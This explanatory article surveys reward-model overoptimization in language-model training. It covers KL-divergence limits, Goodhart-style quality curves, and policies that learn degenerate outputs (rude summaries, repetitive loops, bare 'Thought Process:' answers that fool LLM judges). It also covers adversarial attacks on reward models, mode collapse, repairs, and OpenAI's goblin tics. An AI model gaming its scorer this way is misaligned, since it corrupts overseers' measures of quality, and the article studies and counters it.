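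The researchers also tested how far they could optimize against a reward model before its scores became useless. They trained several policies against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, varying the KL penalty coefficient β, and asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. A β of 0.10 gave a KL divergence of 3.8 nats, 0.07 gave 9.4 and 0.05 gave 19.0. The most heavily optimized policy reached 250 nats. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with further optimization the labelers' approval fell while the reward model's scores kept rising. Eventually those scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

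An appendix contains eight summaries from an overoptimized policy. The summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics begins, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" All eight follow much the same template: someone does something annoying despite a reason not to, followed by three question marks and a list of harmful effects that ends in the same misspelling of "thought". Each summary closes with a rude complaint and a plea for help or change. The researchers note that the summaries still reflect the rough gist of the posts.

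A separate test of the reward models suggests where the pleas came from. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't usually ask for advice. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher about 66% of the time, and a 6.7-billion-parameter one did so about 25% of the time. Requests for advice are common on Reddit, so the policy could have reached the rare outputs through partial credit, starting with ordinary requests and moving step by step towards odder ones that scored slightly higher. However, the paper doesn't trace the wording through training.

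### A large reward model in place of people

Human labels are too expensive to collect for the many measurements needed to fit a curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked its gold score. The prompts covered many kinds of written instruction, not just summarization. This design measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not any gap between the gold model and people.

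Best-of-n reached about 10 nats with 60,000 samples per prompt, while reinforcement learning went much further. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their best-of-n runs reached 8.4 nats with 12,500 samples, whereas some reinforcement-learning runs passed 150 nats. They estimated the two KL values in different ways, so the comparison is only rough.

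With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted one curve to each, writing d for the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The base model's score is zero. The constant α sets the initial gain, and β (not the KL penalty here) sets the loss that builds up later. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α ÷ (2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where ln d = α ÷ β − 1 and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the base model, because its slope becomes infinite there.

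The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to 1,000 samples, or 6 nats, and it then accurately predicted the results up to 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller β in both formulas, so the gold score peaked higher and at a higher KL. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a better score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

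Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because the proxy becomes less reliable on outputs unlike its training data. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are both normally distributed, choosing outputs with higher proxy scores always raises the expected gold score, though by less than the proxy predicts.

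Overoptimized outputs need not be very rare under the base model, because best-of-n sampling also produces them, and it returns only base-model samples. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 by the same measure was a confused sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single questions are noisy, and the best of 30,000 had a gold score of 0.55. On average, though, the gold score did fall at high n, so a fall in true quality is not by itself evidence that a policy produces outputs its base model can't reach.

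### Why reinforcement learning moves further for the same gain

Stiennon and colleagues found that, at a given average reward, labelers judged summaries from PPO and best-of-n to be of similar quality, but PPO's policies were further from the base model. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern. Their explanation is that best-of-n searches close to the base model, so its KL divergence from it grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the last, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

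Sorting outputs by score shows where the extra distance comes from. The KL divergence is exactly

(KL between the two models' distributions of scores) + (average KL among outputs with the same score)

Best-of-n selects only by score, so it keeps the base model's proportions among equally scored outputs and the last term is zero. Reinforcement learning adjusts shared weights using a limited number of rollouts, so it also reinforces incidental features of the rollouts that scored well. If 1,000 wordings of a summary are equally likely and get the same score, a policy that always produces one of them adds 6.9 nats of KL and gains no reward.

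Some of this extra distance comes from stopping training early. For the review classifier, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the highest reward possible at each KL divergence by reweighting samples from the base model. Their policies fell well short of that reward after 2 million continuations, but longer training closed most of the gap.

Policies with equal KL can therefore differ in how much they have been optimized. At 10 nats, a best-of-n policy has usually gained much more reward than a reinforcement-learned one. The proxy score is a better measure for comparing the methods, and Gao and colleagues found that the relation between proxy and gold scores was much more similar across the two methods. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores but peaked at a higher gold score.

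KL can also be a poor guide to overoptimization when the method stays the same. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus on Pythia models of three sizes. At similar KL values, the 2.8-billion-parameter model severely overoptimized, but the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models did not immediately collapse.

### What the KL figures prove about rarity

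The KL divergence of a policy from its base model is the sum of two terms. The first is the extra surprisal, under the base model, of the policy's outputs compared with the base model's own samples. The second is the entropy that the policy has lost, which can't exceed the base model's entropy because the policy's entropy can't be negative. A large enough KL on short texts therefore proves that the policy's outputs are improbable under the base model.

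The summarization policy at 250 nats passes this test. Summaries had to be shorter than 48 tokens, so if the policy kept to that limit, 250 nats is more than 5.2 nats per token. Lost variety could explain all of that only if the base model's own summaries had a perplexity above 180, which is far too high for a model trained to write them. At a perplexity of 20, or 3 nats per token, the base model's entropy would be at most 144 nats. The extra surprisal would then be at least 106 nats, so the base model would typically assign the policy's summaries about 10⁴⁶ times less probability than its own.

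The same argument fails for the policies that labelers liked. The final policies had KL values of 18 nats for the smaller model and 14 for the larger, or about 0.3 to 0.4 nats per token, which a modest loss of variety could explain.

A policy with a KL of that size could also produce outputs that are extremely improbable under the base model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used an automated search to find token strings that a reward model would score highly. The highest-scoring string had a log probability of about −1,340 under the chat model Llama 2, or one in 10⁵⁸². A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved like the base model, would have a KL of only 13.35 nats.

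Gao and colleagues report neither the entropies nor the base-model surprisals needed to separate the two parts. The table of policies in the summarization paper lists only KL. Scoring each summary once with the base model would have given the surprisal.

Stiennon and colleagues calculated log probabilities for another purpose, but these offer a hint. They used a supervised model to measure the probability of summaries, then checked how often the larger reward model scored the more probable of two summaries higher. It did so for 54.5% of pairs written by the supervised model and 44.7% of pairs written by the trained policy, so it slightly favoured less probable text in the second set. Longer summaries are usually less probable, and the reward model did favour length, but it scored the longer summary higher about 60% of the time in both sets, so a growing preference for length can't explain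 the change.

The review-classifier experiment gives more direct evidence about what sampling could have found. The policies of Ziegler and colleagues kept earning higher rewards at KL values where it was no longer feasible to estimate the optimum from base-model samples. This suggests that reinforcement learning reached scores that selecting among base-model samples could not practically match. However, some of the policies' KL did not increase reward, so those scores may have been less rare than the KL implies.

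### The KL penalty as a remedy

Gao and colleagues repeated their PPO runs with KL penalties of different strengths. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Penalized runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL but levelled off sooner, so the penalty worked like early stopping, as the idealized theory suggests. The researchers warn that the result could be sensitive to their training settings.

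Coste and colleagues tried to improve the reward instead. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and reversed 25% of the preference labels in some experiments to imitate disagreement among people. One method gave each output the lowest of the five scores. Another used the average score minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. Both methods rely on the five models making different mistakes, so an output that all five overrate would still earn a high reward.

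With best-of-n, both methods eliminated overoptimization in the tested range. With PPO they only reduced it, but adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a penalty of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold score.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a small KL does not guarantee safety if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the share of outputs with errors above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In that case, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL, yet are no better than the base model in true quality.

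Suppose, for example, that a share 1 ÷ t³ of the base model's outputs score above t, and that the highest scores are all errors. Outputs scoring above 10,000 then make up one in a trillion. A policy that raises their share to one in a thousand, leaving everything else in proportion, increases its average proxy score by more than 10 with a KL divergence from the base model of only about 0.02 nats. Raising the share of outputs that score above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same increase with about 0.0003 nats. If the share above t were e⁻ᵗ, either change would require about 10 nats.

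The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it does not show that training would find outputs this rare. Kwa and colleagues also found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested. When a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 16,000 outputs from a chat model, the scores were approximately normally distributed. The string with a probability of one in 10⁵⁸² scored only 1.9 points above average, so a policy that wrote it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02. The researchers did not search every possible string, but a bounded reward would rule the problem out.

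Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the best policy's true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. This conflicts with the declines in quality found in human and gold-model evaluations. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, and that whatever raises the proxy's error also tends to lower true quality. If so, light tails are not enough to make the KL penalty a reliable safeguard.

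### Replications on newer models

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found the same rise and fall with Qwen3 models trained to write stories. Their reward came from language-model judges that compare two stories and pick the better one. They trained the policies with online DPO, which samples pairs of stories from the current policy and makes the winner more probable relative to the loser. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold standard.

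In one run, with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 Elo, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge was at 542 at that step. Judges that reasoned were more accurate on fixed pairs of human stories than judges that answered immediately, but policies trained with the latter reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Accuracy on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model judges a policy's writing once training has changed it.

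Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how the amount of preference data limits the gain. They model response qualities as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that the expected gain in true quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The bound explains the square root in the earlier curves, and it stops rising once K exceeds the logarithm. The reward model behind the overoptimized summaries learned from about 47,000 comparisons, which would support a KL divergence of at most 11.5 nats under these assumptions. Real reward models generalize from one text to another, so this figure is an illustration, not a limit on that experiment.

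Using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies, Aouad and colleagues found that a scaling law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their measurements. However, they tested best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of the base model's samples, not reinforcement learning. Their results strengthen the case for the square-root law for selection from a fixed distribution, but leave open whether it holds when training changes the policy's distribution.

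Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines at high KL for DPO and related methods, which train directly on preferences. It also describes work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slowed overoptimization, though each round helped less than the last.

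True quality therefore rises and then falls in newer models and under several training methods as well. The exact shape of the reinforcement-learning curve is less certain, because Raychev and colleagues do not fit a formula for quality as a function of KL divergence. Both 2026 experiments also rely on learned gold models, so the 2020 summarization experiment is still the only one of these studies with direct human evidence of the fall.

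## Repetition, stock phrases and empty answers that a scorer rewards

The overoptimized summaries were rude and oddly spelled, but a reader could still tell what each post was about. Other runs have ended in text with almost no content. Some policies repeat a phrase over and over, while others write a short opening, such as "Thought process:", and stop. The base model rarely starts this kind of repetition when sampled, but it easily predicts more of it once it has begun. The empty answers use ordinary wording but end where the base model would normally continue.

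### Why a loop can be both probable and rare

A repetitive text can be far more probable under a language model than any ordinary text and still hardly ever appear in its samples. Each ordinary text is extremely improbable, but there are so many of them that sampling nearly always returns one. Much the same happens with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most likely series of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a probability of about one in 38,000. Any particular series with exactly 10 tails is 3.5 billion times less likely, but there are 17 trillion such series, so together they make up 13% of all results.

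Most of a loop's surprisal comes at its start. Suppose a model has just written a six-token phrase. It repeats the phrase immediately with probability 1 in 1,000, a second time with probability 1 in 10 and a third time with probability 1 in 2. Every later repeat has a probability of 98%. Fifty repeats have a total surprisal of 10.9 nats, of which 6.9 come from the first. The model would write the whole loop about once in 52,000 attempts, but the average surprisal per token over the loop's 300 tokens is only 0.04 nats.

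*Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2024) rewarded a policy for writing text that was probable under its base model. It trained LLaMA2-7B, a pretrained model, to continue Wikipedia passages from their first 64 tokens. The reward was the average log probability per token under a frozen copy of the same model, with no KL penalty. On continuations of 300 tokens, the policy reached an average reward of −0.19, higher than human-written continuations scored, but its text was unnatural and repetitive.

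An average surprisal of 0.19 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 1.2 and adds up to about 57 nats over 300 tokens. If ordinary text had a surprisal of 2 nats per token, it would total 600 nats, so each repetitive text would be about 10²³⁶ times as probable as an ordinary one. The policy's KL divergence can't exceed 57 nats. The overoptimized summarizer reached 250 nats in fewer than 48 tokens and still conveyed the gist. A policy with a moderate KL per token can therefore still produce text that is useless to a reader.

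Rita and colleagues measured the base model's probability for these texts, but they did not count how often it fell into loops by itself. Their other measurements suggest that it rarely did. When the base model wrote freely, its average log probability per token fell as the text grew longer. Frequent loops would have raised the average.

### Repetition under classifiers and reward models

Korbak and colleagues describe a collapse onto a single top-scoring output, which explains the loss of variety but not why the surviving text so often repeats itself. A likely reason is partial credit, since each extra positive word may raise a sentiment classifier's score slightly. After a few repeats, the base model already assigns a high probability to another, so a small change to the weights can lengthen the repetition.

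Ziegler and colleagues' cheerful-writing policy, which produced the same repeated words for every passage, fits this account. Rita and colleagues ran a similar test with film reviews. They gave their policy the first 10 tokens of a positive review and rewarded it with the score of a classifier trained to recognize positive reviews. Without a KL penalty, the policy earned close to the maximum reward, but a 70-billion-parameter chat model rated the naturalness of its reviews near zero. The evidence that these reviews are odd comes from that rating rather than from a measured probability under the base model.

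Reward models trained on preferences can favour repetition too. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The proxy score rose throughout training, but the gold score began to fall steeply after a few thousand steps. When asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, the trained policy wrote that companies should "ensure compliance and ensure integrity and integrity to ensure compliance", and continued in the same way with "trust", "credibility" and "quality". This answer scored 7.1 under the proxy and −0.9 under the gold model.

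Yang and colleagues do not report this answer's probability under the base model, which they could have measured by scoring the answer once. Its surprisal per token was probably high when the chain of "ensure" phrases began and low later, as in the loop illustration, but the nouns keep changing, so the text is less predictable than an exact loop.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy apologized more and more until training collapsed. The paper presents this as a single case study, without event rates or base-model probabilities. Chat models routinely apologize when they refuse a request, so reinforcement learning could have started from a behaviour that the base model sampled at a noticeable rate. That would make the early part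 of the run an example of sharpening. The final answers may still have been improbable, depending on how many apologies they contained and where, but the paper doesn't report those details.

### Short openings that a judge accepts

A program that checks answers may reject a correct one because of how it is written, so developers sometimes use a language model as the judge instead. The judge receives the question, the policy's response and a reference answer, then outputs YES or NO. This seems safer than a reward model that grades style, because the judge can compare the response with the reference answer.

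Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in this arrangement when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, on 30,000 questions, with four responses to each and a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a chat model ten times as large. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged.

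The researchers then gave the policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing else. Another 3% of its answers were "Let's solve this problem step by step," and most of the rest were variants of that sentence. The judge accepted about 90% of these answers as correct.

Nobody measured how often the base model gives such answers. The words are common openings for a solution, so nearly all of the surprisal must come from ending the response there. The training run contained about 120,000 rollouts, so if the base model stopped after an accepted opening once in 10,000 responses, the run would have produced about 12 examples even without any learning. The policy could therefore have found these answers by chance even if the base model gives them quite rarely. It could also have reached them gradually, through shorter and vaguer answers that the judge accepted.

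The KL divergence could have helped show how often the model wrote "Thought Process:" before training. Raising the phrase from one answer in 100 to 94% requires a divergence of at least 4.1 nats, and raising it from one in 10,000 requires at least 8.5. Zhao and colleagues plot the surge in KL but give no figure in the text. If their training code averages KL over tokens, part of the surge may also come from the shorter answers, because 8.5 nats is about 0.02 per token in a 400-token answer but more than 2 per token in a four-token one.

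The penalty could do little to stop the collapse. At a coefficient of 0.01, moving 8.5 nats lowers the reward by only 0.085 (before the run's reward normalization), whereas a reliably accepted answer receives a reward of nearly 1.

To find out how widespread the weakness is, Zhao and colleagues gave a range of judges ten contentless answers to questions from five sets. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The other six were openings, including the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The standard prompt included an instruction to reject any unclear or incomplete solution. The table gives each judge's average acceptance rate across all answers and question sets, and its highest rate for any one answer on any one set. Master-RM-7B is the researchers' repaired judge.

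| Judge | Average accepted | Highest accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Size alone did not help: among Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters rarely accepted empty answers and agreed well with GPT-4o, but acceptance rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the response. In support of this explanation, removing the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's average acceptance on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions,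 acceptance fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is incomplete.

The researchers searched about 1.5 million short sentences and dictionary entries for text that resembled their English openings, and several of the matches were also accepted. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." for half of the arithmetic questions. This wide range of accepted answers makes it easier for a policy to find one by chance.

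### Policies trained to find a reward model's errors

The collapsed run found its empty answers by accident. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained policies to look for such errors on purpose. Their method uses the reward model under attack, called the target, and a second reward model for comparison. If a response scores above the starting model's average under the target, the policy's reward is

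target's score − λ × second model's score

where λ is between 8 and 12. Any other response earns a much lower reward. The large λ pushes the policy towards text that the second model considers terrible and the target still considers above average.

The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and attacked three leading reward models, finding a different weakness in each:

- Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B could give high scores to responses that simply repeated the prompt.
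- Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward could reward a long response with gibberish in the middle.
- Nemotron-4-340B-Reward could give high scores to responses without punctuation.

Four people compared pairs of responses that the target had ranked, without knowing which method had produced each response. They disagreed with the target's rankings on 100%, 83% and 79% of the attack pairs, in the same order. Automated judges were less reliable. For the 70-billion-parameter target, the chat model Llama 405B's rankings differed from the target's on only 24% of the pairs, so the attack may have worked on it too.

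Bukharin and colleagues call these responses out of distribution, but they measure this by how much the two reward models disagree, not by probability under the base model. They kept a response only if the disagreement was at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's responses. This shows that the text is unusual for the reward models, but its rarity under the base model has to be inferred and probably differs among the three cases. A copied prompt becomes easy to predict after a few words, much like a loop. Random text has high surprisal at almost every token. Missing punctuation falls in between. If the base model gives a full stop a probability of 99%, omitting it adds 4.6 nats of surprisal, but omissions should become more probable as the text goes on.

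The results also depend heavily on the reward. For comparison, the researchers trained policies in the ordinary way against the same three reward models, for three times as many steps as gave the best results. People disagreed with the target reward model on only 18% to 24% of the resulting pairs. In a related test with a gold reward model, the overtrained policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as excessive formatting. Reinforcement learning can therefore make an 8-billion-parameter chat model produce gibberish that a strong reward model overrates, but these runs don't suggest that ordinary training usually does.

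### Concentration that comes from the objective

Loss of variety can look like a fault in the training algorithm, but the objective itself can ask for it. Dividing the formula for the best KL-penalized policy at output a by the same formula at output b removes the normalizing constant:

policy(a) ÷ policy(b) = base(a) ÷ base(b) × exp((reward(a) − reward(b)) ÷ β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) use this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* to prove that common settings have optima concentrated on a single high-reward region. One reason is that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. With β at 0.001, an example value from their project page, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The other reason is that when two outputs earn the same reward, as correct answers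 usually do under a programmatic reward, their ratio stays the same as in the base model. If the base model solves a problem one way 99 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, and lowering β does not change this.

A KL penalty can keep every output possible and still allow collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that if the base model gives every output a probability above zero, the optimal policy under the penalty does too, but it infers from this that the penalty prevents collapse. Those probabilities can be far too small to matter. If two outputs are equally likely under the base model and earn rewards of 1 and 0.99, the optimal policy with a KL coefficient β of 0.001 produces the second about once in 22,000 samples.

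The pressure is even stronger without a penalty, as in much current training. Under idealized learning, any lasting difference in reward between two outputs drives the ratio of their probabilities towards zero or infinity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from this that maximizing the average reward causes collapse, and that weak exploration or too small a penalty doesn't fully explain it.

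Other researchers blame the direction of the KL divergence. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning implicitly minimizes the divergence averaged over the policy's own outputs, which lets the policy settle on a few regions of the target distribution and neglect the rest. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) makes the same diagnosis and proposes approximating the divergence averaged over the target. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also recommend trying other measures of divergence.

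The disagreement is about whether the target distribution is already concentrated or the policy fails to cover a varied one. If a policy can match its target exactly, every divergence between them is then zero, so the direction of the KL divergence doesn't affect where training ends. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the target is itself concentrated in common settings, and that reversing the KL penalty doesn't reliably help. The direction can still matter if the policy stops short of the optimum or can't represent it.

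Neither account fully explains the collapse to "Thought Process:". Suppose 20% of the base model's answers to a question are correct, one in 10,000 consists only of that phrase, and the judge accepts both kinds. Both earn the same reward, so the optimal policy would keep their ratio and write the bare phrase about once in 2,000 answers, but the trained policy wrote it 94% of the time.

Shared weights, which the formula ignores, probably account for the gap. Learning to solve one problem helps only a little with the next, but the same two words earn a reward on most of them. Suppose the choice is between two habits: trying to solve the problem, which earns an average reward of 0.2, and writing the opening, which earns 0.9. At a β of 0.01, the formula multiplies the odds of the opening by e⁷⁰, far more than enough to offset a base rate of one in 10,000. An answer that fools a judge on almost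 every question can therefore take over even if the base model has better answers to many of them.

### Repairs and how far they worked

Most fixes change the scorer. The simplest is to stop maximizing the score. Rita and colleagues instead penalized their policy by the squared difference between its score and that of a human-written text for the same prompt. With the base model's log probability as the score, the policy's average came within 1% of the human average and stayed close at lengths well beyond the one used in training. The judge rated its naturalness at 0.32, compared with 0.20 for the base model. On film reviews, a carefully tuned KL penalty could also match the human scores, but small changes in β altered the behaviour drastically. Rita and colleagues' method needs human examples, and it would still reward a strange text that happened to get a typical human score.

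Yang and colleagues instead lowered the score when the reward model was uncertain. They estimated the uncertainty from how far the reward model's weights could vary while still fitting the preference data, then subtracted a multiple of the variance or standard deviation. This considerably reduced overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, where they chose the best of up to 12,500 samples. However, they didn't test the penalty with reinforcement learning, which produced the "ensure compliance" answer and can move much further from the base model.

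Huang and colleagues kept updating the reward model during training and gave it the policy's internal activations as input. Its accuracy on a test set of human preferences rose from about 72% for the frozen model to 77% with one policy and 79% with another. In summarization, the trained policy's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Huang and colleagues do not report whether the apologies disappeared. The updates treat the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest as the better and worse examples, so it isn't obvious how they would remove an existing preference for apologies.

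Training on known failures gave the clearest improvement. Zhao and colleagues cut each of 20,000 worked solutions to its first sentence, labelled the fragments as wrong, and trained the Master-RM judges on these plus 160,000 ordinary examples. The smaller judge's average acceptance of empty answers fell to 0.1%, even though none of the ten test answers was in the training data, and its agreement with human graders remained as high as GPT-4o's. Asking judges to reason first and take a majority vote was much less dependable. It lowered average acceptance from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

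Those tests used fixed lists of answers, whereas a policy can keep searching. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the attack responses to the preference data as examples to reject, retrained the reward model and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual, though in the test with a gold reward model their best score rose only slightly. The procedure tripled the computation required, and it can miss any response that both reward models overrate.

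Two methods address the loss of variety by changing the training objective. The inverse-probability method in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the policy learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues add a bonus to good outputs that the base model rarely produces, aiming to make all good outputs equally likely. Their project page, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), reports more variety with no loss of quality for language models and for a model that designs molecules.

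For a rare output to become as likely as a common one with equal reward, it needs a bonus of β times the logarithm of the ratio of their base probabilities. With β at 0.001, an output 1,000 times rarer needs a bonus of only about 0.007. The correction relies on the scorer to identify good outputs, so it is safe only if the scorer reliably rejects empty answers. If the scorer accepts "Thought process:" as a solution, the same bonus would make that rare answer as likely as the other accepted answers.

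## Unusual words in deployed models' answers and reasoning

Loops and empty answers make a model useless, so developers usually notice them before release. Odd words scattered through otherwise useful text are easier to miss, and some have reached the public. OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek have published measurements taken during training, which show odd wording becoming more common as reinforcement learning went on. Most other evidence comes from finished models, so it can show that a model writes strangely but can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of pretraining or of fine-tuning on examples.

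### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors. The rise for "goblin" multiplies its frequency by 2.75, which lowers its surprisal by only about one nat.

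Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in them as in other answers. The instruction explains part of that difference, because a model told to be playful will use more whimsical metaphors even without extra training.

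OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. Those outputs may also have been more playful in other ways, so the words themselves didn't necessarily raise the score. This makes little difference for training, because the update reinforces the words even if something else in the output earned the higher score.

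Even a slight preference for a word can make it much more common in a model's answers. If each training step raised the odds of mentioning a goblin by 1%, the odds would grow about 2.7-fold in 100 steps. Raising the share of answers that mention a goblin from one in 10,000 to one in 100 requires a KL divergence of only 0.036 nats per answer. These figures are illustrative, but they fit OpenAI's experience that the habit developed gradually, without a spike in any training metric.

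OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins also became more common in answers without it. OpenAI found that, over the course of training, the frequency of the words rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. Shared weights would produce this pattern. If an update adds the same amount to a rare word's log-odds under every prompt, it multiplies the word's frequency by the same factor. These measurements are much better evidence about reinforcement learning than the comparison between released models, because they come from successive points in one training process.

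The habit then also spread through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, often taken from an earlier model's output. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A model that imitates such examples learns to use these words even where no reward favours them, and it starts its own reinforcement learning already using them more often.

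OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI had to add an instruction against them in Codex. Because the company changed the rewards and the data together, the results can't be used to determine how much each had contributed to the creature words.

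In the goblin case, reinforcement learning made a rare habit more common, and fine-tuning on the models' own answers helped spread it. "Goblin" is an ordinary word in an ordinary kind of metaphor, and nothing suggests that the base model could not have produced it in a feasible number of samples.

### Mixed languages in DeepSeek's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. A programmatic reward usually checks only the answer, so the chain of thought can change a lot without lowering the reward. For example, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model using GRPO, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples, and rewarded correct answers in the right format. Its chains of thought became hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese.

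The pretrained model had learned from a lot of text in both languages. Bilingual people also switch languages in their notes, so R1-Zero's switching could have started from something the pretrained model already did occasionally.

DeepSeek first fine-tuned the successor, DeepSeek-R1, on readable examples. During reinforcement learning, it added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the language of the reasoning became steadily less consistent during training. Adding it kept consistency stable, with about the same mathematics scores and slightly lower coding scores. The lower coding scores could mean that switching languages helps a little, but a slight drop would not be surprising even if switching were useless, because any second reward diverts some of the training from producing correct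 answers.

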